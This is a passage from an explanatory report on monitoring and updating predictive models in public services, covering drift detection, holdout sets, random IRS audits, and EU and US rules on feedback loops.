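Retraining also delayed alarms after a real change. When the inputs suddenly lost 80% of their influence on the outcome, the median alarm came 80 observations later with a retrained model than with a fixed one. When they lost 50%, more than half of the simulations with retraining produced no alarm, often because the model had recovered before the CUSUM reached its limit.

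In one simulation, doctors trusted the model enough to treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. If the model then became wrong mainly about high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of those patients remained untreated. Trust made little difference if the errors were as large among low-risk patients. The method also lost 30% of its power to detect a change if doctors altered their use of unrecorded information just as the model began to fail.

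### The nausea model during COVID-19

The researchers tried the method on past records from 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. Extra treatment meant at least two anti-nausea drugs. They trained the model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 and then kept its formula unchanged. The next 200 patients provided a baseline, and monitoring began in mid-December 2019 with a target false-alarm rate of 20%.

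The alarm came in late 2020. The CUSUM had begun rising in May, which suggests a delay of roughly half a year, although nobody knows exactly when the change began. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed the mix of surgical patients and their general health. The alarm could not show which of these changes was responsible.

In a second test, the model retrained after every ten patients, using 40% of the new records for training and the other 60% for monitoring. Its calibration showed no detectable change. Its AUC, which had dropped to 0.59 early in the pandemic, recovered to 0.63, which is still weak.

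This comparison supports retraining less strongly than it appears to. Because the records were split, the second monitor took longer to collect its baseline and started only in October 2020, months after the first CUSUM had begun to rise. Both tests also relied on the first assumption, that among patients with the same score, anti-nausea treatment was unrelated to underlying risk. An anaesthetist who remembered a patient being sick after an earlier operation could easily violate this assumption.

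### Six procedures for a readmission model

The 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues asks what a monitor should measure. It imagines a hospital model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. The researchers compared three criteria:

- **Average performance.** The positive and negative predictive values stay above set levels.
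- **Subgroup performance.** The same is true in each group that the hospital has chosen to check.
- **Overconfidence.** Predictions are not too extreme for any kind of patient. A prediction of 90% fails if the true risk is 80%, but a prediction of 70% would pass.

They tested each criterion with two sources of data. In one, clinicians decided who got an appointment. In the other, patients were assigned at random, with known probabilities that favoured the model's recommendation. The six procedures need different assumptions:

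| Criterion | With random assignment | With clinicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average or subgroup performance | Every kind of patient has some chance of each option | The same, and no unrecorded influence on decisions |
| Overconfidence | No further assumption | No unrecorded influence on decisions |

The first two criteria use inverse-probability weighting, as in the correction for police visits. When clinicians decide who gets an appointment, the hospital must first run a preliminary study to estimate each patient's chance of getting one. The more closely clinicians follow the model, the more extreme the weights become, and the method fails if they always follow it. The overconfidence check needs neither weights nor a preliminary study.

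The simulations changed the true risks after 500 patients, by either 10 or 20 percentage points. The change affected all patients, a subgroup the hospital was checking, or a subgroup that only partly matched those it was checking. It applied to outcomes either with or without an appointment, which made 12 settings in total. All six procedures had a target false-alarm rate of 10% over 4,000 patients.

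The overconfidence check consistently detected the change best. Its advantage was generally largest when the change was small or affected few patients. The comparison slightly favoured the other two criteria, because the researchers gave them more sensitive limits than usual.

A seventh, naive procedure ignored the effect of the appointments. It was the fastest when the change affected everyone, but only because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use. In other settings it was among the slowest. A hospital impressed by its speed in one test could later find that it missed a failure in a smaller group.

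Random assignment sped up detection when the risks changed for patients with an appointment, because clinicians gave appointments less often and random assignment provided more of these cases. It slowed detection when the risks changed for patients without one. The study presents the delays as curves and gives no average for each procedure, so it is better evidence for ranking the procedures than for estimating how many patients a hospital would need to detect a change.

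Feng and colleagues consider the overconfidence check with ordinary clinical decisions a reasonable choice for this model, but the check's alarms are harder to interpret. An alarm might mean that the model has deteriorated, that it was never well calibrated, or that it is wrong about one very small group.

### Drift detectors on real records

Both papers look for a change in the relation between scores and outcomes. Other detectors use only inputs or scores, so they can give a warning before any outcomes are known. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested one such detector on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model to predict death within two weeks and compared the distribution of its outputs between patient groups or time periods.

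The detector found no shift when two hospitals made a seemingly important change, switching to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. At another hospital, it found harmful shifts when the numbers of two other blood tests changed. The model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and one of the shifts lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

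The result also depended on the period examined. The researchers found no overall shift when they compared the whole pandemic with earlier records, but with a 14-day moving window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Input drift can also be harmless. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that its monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test, LDH. That test had little influence on the score, but the same shift in a more important input could have affected the predictions. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that the inputs in fraud records shifted, but a model's performance did not fall significantly in any of four later periods, each with 59,054 cases.

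A model can also lose accuracy without input drift, which is easy to simulate. In the 2022 simulations by Feng and colleagues, the distribution of patients' recorded characteristics stayed the same while the relation between those characteristics and the outcome changed, so an input monitor would have had nothing to detect. Hospital examples without any input drift are harder to find because inputs and outcomes often change together. The closest case here is the veterans' score, which deteriorated just as much without the suspect inputs.

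*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) tested widely used drift detection methods on artificial and real data. SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best overall, but the rankings varied considerably with the conditions. An agency would therefore benefit from testing several methods on its own past records, with artificial changes added at known dates.

Such a test would still not measure the effect of the agency's response. The Toronto study simulated deployment on archived records, so its model did not influence anyone's care. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that only a few recent reports describe monitoring in routine clinical operation.

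### Late labels, small groups and too many alarms

Input and score monitors are attractive mainly because outcomes can take so long to arrive. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* describes accuracy as the ideal measure to track but often an impractical one, because staff might have to follow patients for years and order tests beyond their normal care. The outcome takes a year to arrive for Scotland's admission score and took about five for Wisconsin's dropout warnings, so an accuracy chart in Wisconsin would have described pupils who had long since left the school that received the warning.

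Changes also take longer to detect in small groups. Suppose only 10 of the benefits office's 100 flagged claims each month come from one district, and the error rate among them falls from 40% to 34%, or about one fewer error every two months. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate as before would need roughly three and a half years to detect the fall, compared with seven months for the whole office. Davis and colleagues suggest that small health organisations could pool their data to monitor a shared model. Pooling would reduce random noise, but it could also hide a problem that affects only one organisation.

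Checking many groups or inputs separately creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. If an agency monitors 20 independent subgroups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, it has a 64% chance of at least one. Testing each of 48 inputs weekly at the 5% significance level would produce about 125 false alarms a year.

Staff who receive too many alarms are likely to start ignoring them. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, identifies this alarm fatigue as one of the main problems practitioners report. It recommends recording what normal variation looks like, including seasonal patterns and planned changes, before setting alarm limits.

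An agency can also reduce alarms by deciding in advance how large an error must be to matter. Davis and colleagues point out that a statistically significant change may have no clinical importance. An error near the treatment cutoff can change who gets help, while the same error far from the cutoff may change nothing. They add that users may notice a model is failing before monitoring detects it, so their complaints are also worth collecting.

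### Investigate or retrain

Some systems could retrain automatically whenever a detector finds drift. In the Toronto study, this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Subasri and colleagues report that it raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with a model that was not retrained. That figure is hard to believe, so the study is better evidence that retraining helped than of how much it helped. An increase of 0.44 implies that the model without retraining scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, whereas they report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for various diagnostic groups in their test data.

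An alarm does not reveal its cause, and different causes need different responses. Leest and colleagues imagine a shopping website where visits from younger users suddenly drop. If an advertising campaign has temporarily brought in more older customers, the company can wait. If younger people's behaviour has really changed, the company should retrain the model. If a fault has corrupted the data, it should repair the fault, since a retrained model would learn from the bad data.

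A public service has to consider a fourth explanation, that its staff are preventing the outcome. If they are, automatic retraining would be naive updating, and the alarm would stop because the new score matched the altered outcomes. This danger is greatest when a fall in positive predictive value triggers the alarm. Automatic retraining is safer when the response to a score cannot affect the label, or when the training data come only from untreated cases and one of the two assumptions about them holds.

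*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of maintaining a model. A fixed formula is cheap and easy to explain, but it can stay in use long after it has become inaccurate. The developers of EuroSCORE, a European model of the risk of heart surgery, did not produce a second version for about 13 years. A model that updates continually reacts fastest, but each version can be tested on only the next patient, and a patient whose health has not changed may get a different score from one day to the next. As a middle option, an agency can monitor a model continuously and update it only when the results justify it, though this causes some delay.

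A model that needs to change may not need full retraining. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without refitting the whole formula, and Davis and colleagues note that retraining does not always improve on it. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. But recalibration usually keeps people in the same order of risk, so it would not change which veterans fall into the top 10%.

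To rule out the fourth explanation, investigators need to know which flagged people received help. They can then check whether the response rate has changed and compare outcomes among untreated people with the same score. If staff help nearly everyone the model flags, too few untreated people will remain for this comparison, whatever the statistical method. For such cases, Feng and colleagues cite a proposal to withhold the model's recommendations for some randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical.

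## Keeping part of the data free of the model's influence

A service that withholds its model's score for some randomly chosen people creates a holdout set. Staff still deal with these people in the usual way, but the score plays no part, so analysts can retrain the model on their records without building in its own effects. The main alternatives have different costs and weaknesses:

| Method | What it identifies | Main cost | When it fails |
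|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout set | Risk under ordinary practice, without the score | Some people miss any benefit of the score | Staff apply what the score has taught them to people in the set |
| Random inspections | The error rate that inspectors would find across all cases | Many inspections find nothing | Inspectors overlook errors, or the sample is too small |
| Randomised follow-up | Risk with and without a particular action | Some high-risk people miss the action | Missing the action would be dangerous |
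| Reweighting by the chance of examination | The average for all cases, from a sample that favours some | Less precise estimates | Some cases had no chance of examination, or nobody knows the chances |
| Recording every action | Risk with and without the action, if the records are complete | Staff time and better computer systems | Staff act on facts that they do not record |
| Freezing the model | Nothing new, but the model cannot learn from its own effects | Accuracy falls as conditions change | Conditions change quickly |

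### How large a holdout set should be

A larger holdout set gives analysts more data and produces a better score for everyone else, but more people go without one. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, write the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k1 × n + k2(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of people and n is the size of the holdout set. The average cost is k1 for a person without a score and k2(n) for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n records. The cost can be anything the service wants to reduce, such as emergency admissions.

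Moving one more person into the holdout set deprives that person of the benefit of a score, which is k1 − k2(n), but slightly improves the score for the other N − n people. When n is small, the improvement matters more. As n grows, each extra record improves the score less and fewer people remain to benefit, while the person held out loses more because the score has become better. The best holdout size is the one at which the loss to that person equals the total gain to the others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that such a size exists if extra data bring diminishing returns, a well-trained score is better than none, and k1 does not depend on n.

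One of their test cases has 100,000 people, with k1 = 0.4 and k2(n) = 10,000 × n^(−1.2) + 0.2. If the cost is the share of people who have a bad outcome, that share is 40% without a score and would approach 20% with a score trained on unlimited data. The formula gives these totals:

| Holdout size | Bad outcomes in the holdout set | Bad outcomes among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 53,600 | 55,600 |
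| 10,000 | 4,000 | 32,300 | 36,300 |
| 20,000 | 8,000 | 21,500 | 29,500 |
| 27,250 | 10,900 | 18,000 | 28,900 |
| 40,000 | 16,000 | 13,800 | 29,800 |
| 60,000 | 24,000 | 8,700 | 32,700 |

The best size for the set is about 27,250 people, but any size from 20,000 to 40,000 keeps the total number of bad outcomes within about 3% of the minimum. Making the set too small does more harm than making it too large. A set of 10,000, which is 17,250 too small, adds about 7,400 bad outcomes, while a set that is 17,250 too large adds about 1,500. With only 5,000 records, the score is so poor that the service would do better to score nobody, which would lead to 40,000 bad outcomes.

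The share of people who need to be held out shrinks as the population grows. If k2(n) has the form c + a/n, the best holdout size is √(aN / (k1 − c)), so a population 100 times as large needs a holdout set only ten times as large. A single hospital would have to withhold the score from a much larger share of its patients than a national health service would.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also work through a more realistic case, a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assume 80,000 pregnancies a year and a model retrained every five years, so N is 400,000. The best holdout set has 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. With a set of that size, the expected number of cases over the five years is 8,172. A second method, which assumes less about how the score improves with data, gives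 a larger set of 13,313 women but almost the same expected number of cases, 8,164.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many extra cases of pre-eclampsia the holdout set would cause. The paper gives the rate without the score as 2.2% in one place and 2.35% in another, and the rate with the score works out at about 2.04%. The holdout set would therefore cause between 17 and 32 extra cases in five years. Using the score for everyone else would prevent between about 630 and 1,230 cases, compared with nobody having a score.

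The estimate rests partly on artificial records, which the researchers used to work out how the score improves with training because they did not have the original patient data. The paper is also inconsistent about aspirin, which lowers the risk to 63% of its original level in the text but to 37% in the formula. A real service would also have to find out how much harm a less accurate score does. It could give some patients scores from deliberately undertrained models, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call ethically tenuous, or ask experts to guess.

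### Freezing the model or retraining it

Freezing a model avoids naive updating, and everyone still gets a score. Whether it is better than naive updating depends on how fast conditions change and how strongly people respond to the score. In an earlier example, patients' risk without follow-up rose from 40% to 50%, but nurses' calls kept recorded admissions down to 30%. A frozen model would still predict 40%, 10 points too low, while a naively retrained model would predict 30%, 20 points too low. If nobody had acted on the score, the retrained model would have correctly predicted 50%, making it more accurate than the frozen one.

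Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that freezing the model and naively updating it both do worse than using a holdout set when the population is large enough and drift continues. They compare the methods by excess harm, meaning the harm beyond what would occur with a perfect score. With a frozen model, excess harm grows at least in proportion to the population, because serving more people does not correct an outdated formula. The same is true of naive updating, because more data only make the model a more precise estimate of the wrong risk. With a holdout set, a larger population supplies enough records for better and more frequent updates, and excess harm can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. A population 1,000 times as large would then have about 100 times the excess harm.

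In their simulation of gradual drift, the cost rose over time with the frozen model and rose sharply with naive updating. With a holdout set, the cost stayed low except for short spikes when the service withheld scores.

The proof does not show that small agencies, or agencies with little drift, need a holdout set. In the Scottish test of an admission model trained in 2014, accuracy had not fallen significantly by 2017, so freezing a model may be reasonable for a few years. But without a comparison group, staff may not notice when a frozen model is out of date.

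### Who may go without a score

The cost function adds up outcomes for everyone, so larger gains for others can outweigh harm to people in the holdout set. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* examines when a health service may make that trade-off, contrasting Scotland's SPARRA score with the Epic Sepsis Model.

A patient without a SPARRA score can still receive any treatment, so withholding the score is unlikely to cause immediate or serious harm. Without a sepsis alert, however, staff may miss a life-threatening case. Patients covered by the alert are in hospital and may be too ill to give meaningful consent. The paper concludes that a holdout set for the sepsis alert would grossly violate research ethics, even with consent.

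Supporters of holdout sets reply that going without one also harms patients. Naive updating gives everyone a worse score and leaves the service with no unaffected outcomes that would reveal the error. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that leaving out a holdout set can be the unethical choice, because a holdout set confines the harm to a limited group. *Ethical considerations* adds that freezing, naive updating and holdout sets each breach some ethical principle, so a breach alone cannot rule any of them out.

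This reply is convincing for SPARRA, where each person in the holdout set risks little and an inaccurate score could affect patients throughout Scotland. It is much weaker for sepsis, because the danger of inaccurate alerts does not entitle a hospital to withhold a potentially life-saving warning from a patient. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues allow for this by treating k1 as infinite when no one can be left without a score, in which case the service has to accept a less accurate model.

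The usual justification for a medical trial, that doctors are unsure which treatment is better, doesn't fully apply either, because a service that updates a score normally believes the score helps. The exception is a new score whose benefit nobody has established. A randomly chosen holdout set can then also test whether the score helps, by comparing outcomes inside and outside the set. *Ethical considerations* mentions a trial in Wales of a score for emergency admissions, which used a stepped-wedge design, in which every site eventually gets the score but the starting dates are random. The sites still waiting act as a temporary comparison group.

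Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so the retrained model could be less accurate for everyone else. A service could instead choose whole hospitals or districts at random. All patients in one place would then get the same care, and doctors treating patients in the holdout set would not be influenced by scores they had seen for other patients. But care would depend on where people live, and a few districts may not represent the country. Withholding scores without consent could also damage trust in the health service, a harm that the cost function leaves out.

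### Randomising the response and recording it

A service can also give everyone a score and randomise what happens next. In the earlier follow-up example, flagged patients had a 40% risk of an emergency admission, and a nurse's call halved it. If the service picks 20 of the 100 flagged patients at random to go without a call, about 8 of them will go into hospital instead of 4. Their admission rate shows the risk without a call, and comparing it with the rate for the other 80 shows the effect of calling.

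Twenty patients are too few for a useful estimate, because the 95% confidence interval around 40% would run from about 19% to 61%. Combining ten such groups narrows it to between 33% and 47%, but those groups would have about 40 extra admissions in total. The score can also still influence the comparison, because a GP who sees a score of 40% may change a patient's medicines even if no nurse calls. A holdout set avoids this by withholding the score.

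*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* suggests controlled interventions as another remedy. For example, a service could fix in advance what staff must do at each score, so that analysts know how the score affected treatment. But this would take away professional discretion, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that in the United Kingdom it would bring a score under medical-device regulation. Many British scores are therefore for information only.

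A service can record its actions without denying anyone a score or a treatment. If it records who got a call, analysts can estimate the risk separately for people with and without one. But the two groups may differ. Suppose the 20 patients whom nurses fail to reach are sicker than the rest, and 10 of them go into hospital, along with 15 of the 80 whom the nurses reach. A call then appears to cut the risk from 50% to 19%. If the 80 would have had a 37.5% risk without a call, the true effect is much smaller, and the risk for all 100 without calls is 40%, not the 50% seen among the patients nurses didn't reach.

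Analysts can correct for this only if the records include whatever made the unreached patients different. *Ethical considerations* says that no part of the health system yet has data this complete. Even a full list of treatments would not show which ones the score caused, because a surgeon who operates on a high-scoring patient might have operated anyway. Records of actions also did not restore specificity in the retraining tests by Vaid and colleagues, though such records can show whether anyone used the score.

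### Random tax audits in the United States

Choosing people at random for an inspection burdens them rather than withholding help. The US Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) National Research Program audits a random sample of individual tax returns almost line by line. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, explain that the IRS uses these results, not those of ordinary audits, to train a formula that scores other returns for ordinary audits. This avoids the kind of loop in the earlier benefits example, because the cases that the formula selects never become its training data.

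The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces the programme's size in *Tax Gap* (2024). The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time.

| Tax year | Returns in the sample | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | All |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | All |
| 2016 | 3,400 | All |
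| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | All |
| 2019 | 8,000 | 5,500 |
| 2020 | 1,500 | All |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 |

In two years, the last column differs from the sample size because the IRS has redesigned the programme. According to GAO's *Tax Gap*, the IRS now uses AI models to predict the errors in each return. It draws 1,500 returns at random from subgroups based partly on how much each return could improve the models, then adds 2,500 returns that are likely to produce a large tax change. The first sample can still represent all taxpayers, because every return has a chance of selection. The second can help find unpaid tax, but reweighting cannot make it representative unless the IRS knows each return's chance of selection. If the IRS trained its selection formula on the second sample without such a correction, the feedback loop could return.

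Cutting the random sample from 14,000 returns to 1,500 also makes the margin of error about three times as wide, other things being equal. The loss of precision is serious for particular groups, such as people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The sample used to include more than 2,500 of their returns and now has fewer than 500. IRS officials told GAO that they were exploring ways to fill such gaps with data from ordinary audits, which would again require a correction for how the IRS chose those audits.

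### What random audits cost

The cost per audit gives a rough idea of what the programme costs. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that auditing a taxpayer in person costs an average of $5,218 in the bottom half of incomes and $15,170 in the top 0.1%. At those rates, 14,000 audits would cost $73 million to $212 million, and 1,500 would cost $8 million to $23 million. Random audits may cost more, because they cover the whole return while ordinary audits usually concentrate on a few issues.

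The random audits also bring in money. Boning and colleagues found that people paid more tax for at least 14 years after being randomly audited. The present value of this extra tax was 3.2 times the amount that the audit itself raised, so random audits are less wasteful than their immediate revenue suggests.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) describes how the audits also burden taxpayers, even those who have done nothing wrong, with professional fees, time spent gathering documents, and stress. It recommends paying those whose audits lead to no change, and considering whether to waive any extra tax that the audits uncover unless there is fraud. In 1995, a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000, but Congress did not adopt it. Instead, the IRS stopped an earlier version of the programme under political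 pressure.

The interruption shows what can happen when an agency has to freeze its model. GAO's *Tax Administration* found in 2003 that the last detailed study of compliance dated from the late 1980s, so the IRS was working with outdated information. The Taxpayer Advocate Service believes that the old formulas probably led to more audits of honest taxpayers and less revenue. This is plausible, but it does not separate the effect of the old formulas from the effects of other changes at the IRS.

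Random selection also cannot reveal errors that auditors miss. The IRS adjusts statistically for undetected errors, which raises its estimate of under-reported individual tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. In a pilot with very high-income taxpayers, specialist examiners generally found different problems from those the programme's usual examiners found. The selection itself can also go wrong. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka (2022) describes an inspector general's finding that a programming error, apparently dating from 2010, had affected the random selection.

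### Collecting tax and measuring it at the same time

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both recover unpaid tax and estimate the average error across all taxpayers. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they already knew what an audit of each return would find. Each year, a selection method picked 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it was retrained on the results a year later. They ran every method on 20 different subsets of the data.

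Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, groups returns by predicted error. It picks a group at random, giving groups with larger predicted errors better odds, then picks a return at random within that group. Because the researchers know each return's chance of selection, they can use inverse-probability weighting, as in the correction for police visits.

| Selection method | Tax recovered | Bias in the estimated average | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
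|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted error | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted error plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Adaptive bin sampling recovered more than three times as much tax as random audits. Its estimates had almost no bias, but this means only that their errors nearly average out over many repetitions. Its typical error, which combines bias and spread, was about 31%, compared with 19% for auditing the cases with the highest predicted errors and 10% for adding some random audits to those. With ten times as many audits, the spread of adaptive bin sampling would fall to about 10%, whereas a biased method may stay biased however many audits it uses. Henderson and colleagues consider an estimate without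 a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes, though an agency with only a few hundred audits might reasonably accept one.

Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted errors recovered the most tax, even though the model retrained on its own selections. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes and yearly changes in the returns led it to select varied cases anyway. They warn that this may not happen in a larger population. In this experiment, an agency that tracked only revenue would have missed that its estimate of the average error was badly biased.

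### Staff cuts since 2025

Random audits need examiners, and the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, according to an inspector general's finding reported in The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). The division that audits small businesses and self-employed people started no new examinations from March to September 2025. Its examiners also carry out the random audits, so the pause probably delayed those too.

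The teams that design the samples have shrunk as well. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support or develop AI tools. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the research group responsible for the random-audit samples lost 63 people who worked on AI. According to FedScoop, an official from that group told GAO that the IRS might shelve a model for selecting audits because it might no longer have the staff to carry out the audits.

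By August 2025, the IRS had finished documenting how its sampling models work and when to update them, but it had paused developing a process for validating them because of other priorities.

The published estimates still depend on old audits. Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the projected tax gap of $696 billion for 2022 is based on random audits from 2014–2016, adjusted to match later tax returns. The update due in autumn 2025 was still delayed in 2026, when the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, questioned how useful the estimates were. Johnson, who set up the current research programme at the IRS, accepts that a review may be justified but argues that the updates should continue in the meantime, because they give a baseline for measuring the effects of the staff cuts.

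## Monitoring rules and what agencies do in practice

The delayed tax-gap estimates show how easily an agency can let measurement lapse when nothing compels it to continue. Several governments require some monitoring of consequential AI systems after they enter use. Their rules mostly let the agency or its supplier choose what to measure and how often, which are the choices that matter most for feedback loops.

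### The European rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, explicitly addresses feedback loops. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they enter use must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

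The article plainly covers a fraud model that adjusts itself after every investigation, but it is less clear whether it covers one that analysts retrain once a year.

The wording gives some support to a broad reading because it sets no minimum frequency for learning. A model retrained every January on the previous year's investigations has, in an ordinary sense, continued to learn since it entered use. A narrow reading would also let developers avoid the rule by saving up data and retraining on it all at once, although the resulting loop could be just as strong. In the benefits example, the split of inspections persisted because of what inspectors recorded, no matter how often the model was retrained.

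However, the Act's preamble links adaptiveness to self-learning, which lets a system change while in use. A model that analysts refit in an office and then reinstall does not change itself. Separately, if retraining such a model amounts to a "substantial modification", the Act requires the developer to assess the new version much as if it were a new product.

The broad reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the narrow one is plausible enough that an agency shouldn't assume the rule covers its annual retraining. This ambiguity matters less because Article 10 requires developers to examine training data for likely biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That duty applies to any high-risk model that learns from data, so it would cover an annually retrained model. It would also cover a replacement whose training data an older model had influenced,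 as may have happened with version 4 of Scotland's SPARRA score.

Both articles are about bias, but some loops start with an accurate score. In the follow-up example, the original estimate of 40% was correct, and the nurses' calls then reduced admissions to 24%. A developer who checked the first model for biased outputs would find none, and the retrained model's estimate would match the latest records. The articles are therefore easier to apply to self-fulfilling predictions than to self-defeating ones.

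The list of high-risk uses includes tools that assess a person's risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim, but has no entry for software that ranks streets or districts by predicted crime. The patrol forecasts in the Oakland and Baltimore simulations therefore seem to fall outside these rules.

### Who monitors, and with which records

The Act divides monitoring between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A city that builds and uses its own welfare model is both provider and deployer.

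Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must have a monitoring plan and must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, the monitoring must also cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, a hospital supplier might have to consider whether a kidney-injury model was changing the outcomes that a mortality model predicts.

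Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and give the provider relevant information. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator.

This division can leave the provider without the records needed to understand its model. The provider knows the formula, but only the deployer knows, for example, whether a nurse called the patient. Neither article expressly requires the deployer to record how staff responded to each score, but a provider can require this in its instructions.

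Police records are a harder case because the duty to share monitoring data does not cover law-enforcement agencies' sensitive operational data. A provider might never see when and where officers patrolled, so it could not tell whether a rise in recorded offences came from more crime or more officers.

The rules on keeping logs can cause a similar problem. Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. Scotland's admission score predicts events over a year, and Wisconsin's dropout labels took about five years to arrive. An agency in either position that deleted its logs after six months would have no scores to compare with the outcomes when they arrived.

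### When the European duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026. According to an independent guide of the same title, the changes took effect on 27 July and delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

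| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as decisions on benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the Act as passed in 2024, a high-risk system already in use is generally exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Agencies should confirm that date in the amended text, because the July regulation moved the deadlines on which it partly depends.

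If the 2030 date stands, a city that introduced a welfare model in autumn 2026 and retrained it every autumn could retrain it three times before it had to comply. It would have to comply sooner if one of those rounds counted as a significant change in design.

### Federal agencies in the United States

American federal agencies already have monitoring duties. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health or access to services.

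OMB presumes that certain uses meet this definition, including patient risk assessment, crime forecasting and benefit fraud detection. The presumption would cover the Veterans Health Administration's admission score if doctors used it as a principal basis for decisions about care.

For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system and have people review it periodically, where feasible. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its context or its data. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the minimum practices. They must safely stop using any system that does not comply.

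Some of OMB's other requirements would help with feedback loops. Before deploying a system, an agency must assess the system's expected benefit against the agency's existing process. This gives the agency a reason to measure outcomes before the system can affect them. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

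However, OMB does not specify measures, alarm limits or a review interval. It also does not require agencies to find out whether the model itself caused a change in the data. An agency could apparently meet the monitoring requirement by naively retraining the model whenever accuracy fell.

The definition of high-impact AI could also leave some feedback loops unmonitored. If a score is one factor among many, an official may conclude that it is not a principal basis for any decision and so falls outside the definition. SPARRA is a score of this kind, but its developers think doctors' responses to version 3 may have affected the training data for version 4.

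An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if compliance would increase overall risks or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must review each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer approves them and people can opt out where possible, but the agency should still apply the practices where it can. Monitoring is especially valuable in a pilot because the system is still easy to stop. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model after discovering uneven errors during a pilot.

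The memorandum does not bind state or local governments, so it would not have applied to Los Angeles's patrol forecasts, Wisconsin's dropout warnings or Allegheny County's child-protection score.

### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for updates to medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs fresh authorisation for a significant change. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, the manufacturer can get approval for certain future changes when it first submits the device. The plan has three parts:

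- **Planned changes.** The manufacturer describes what it intends to alter, such as refitting the model on newer records.
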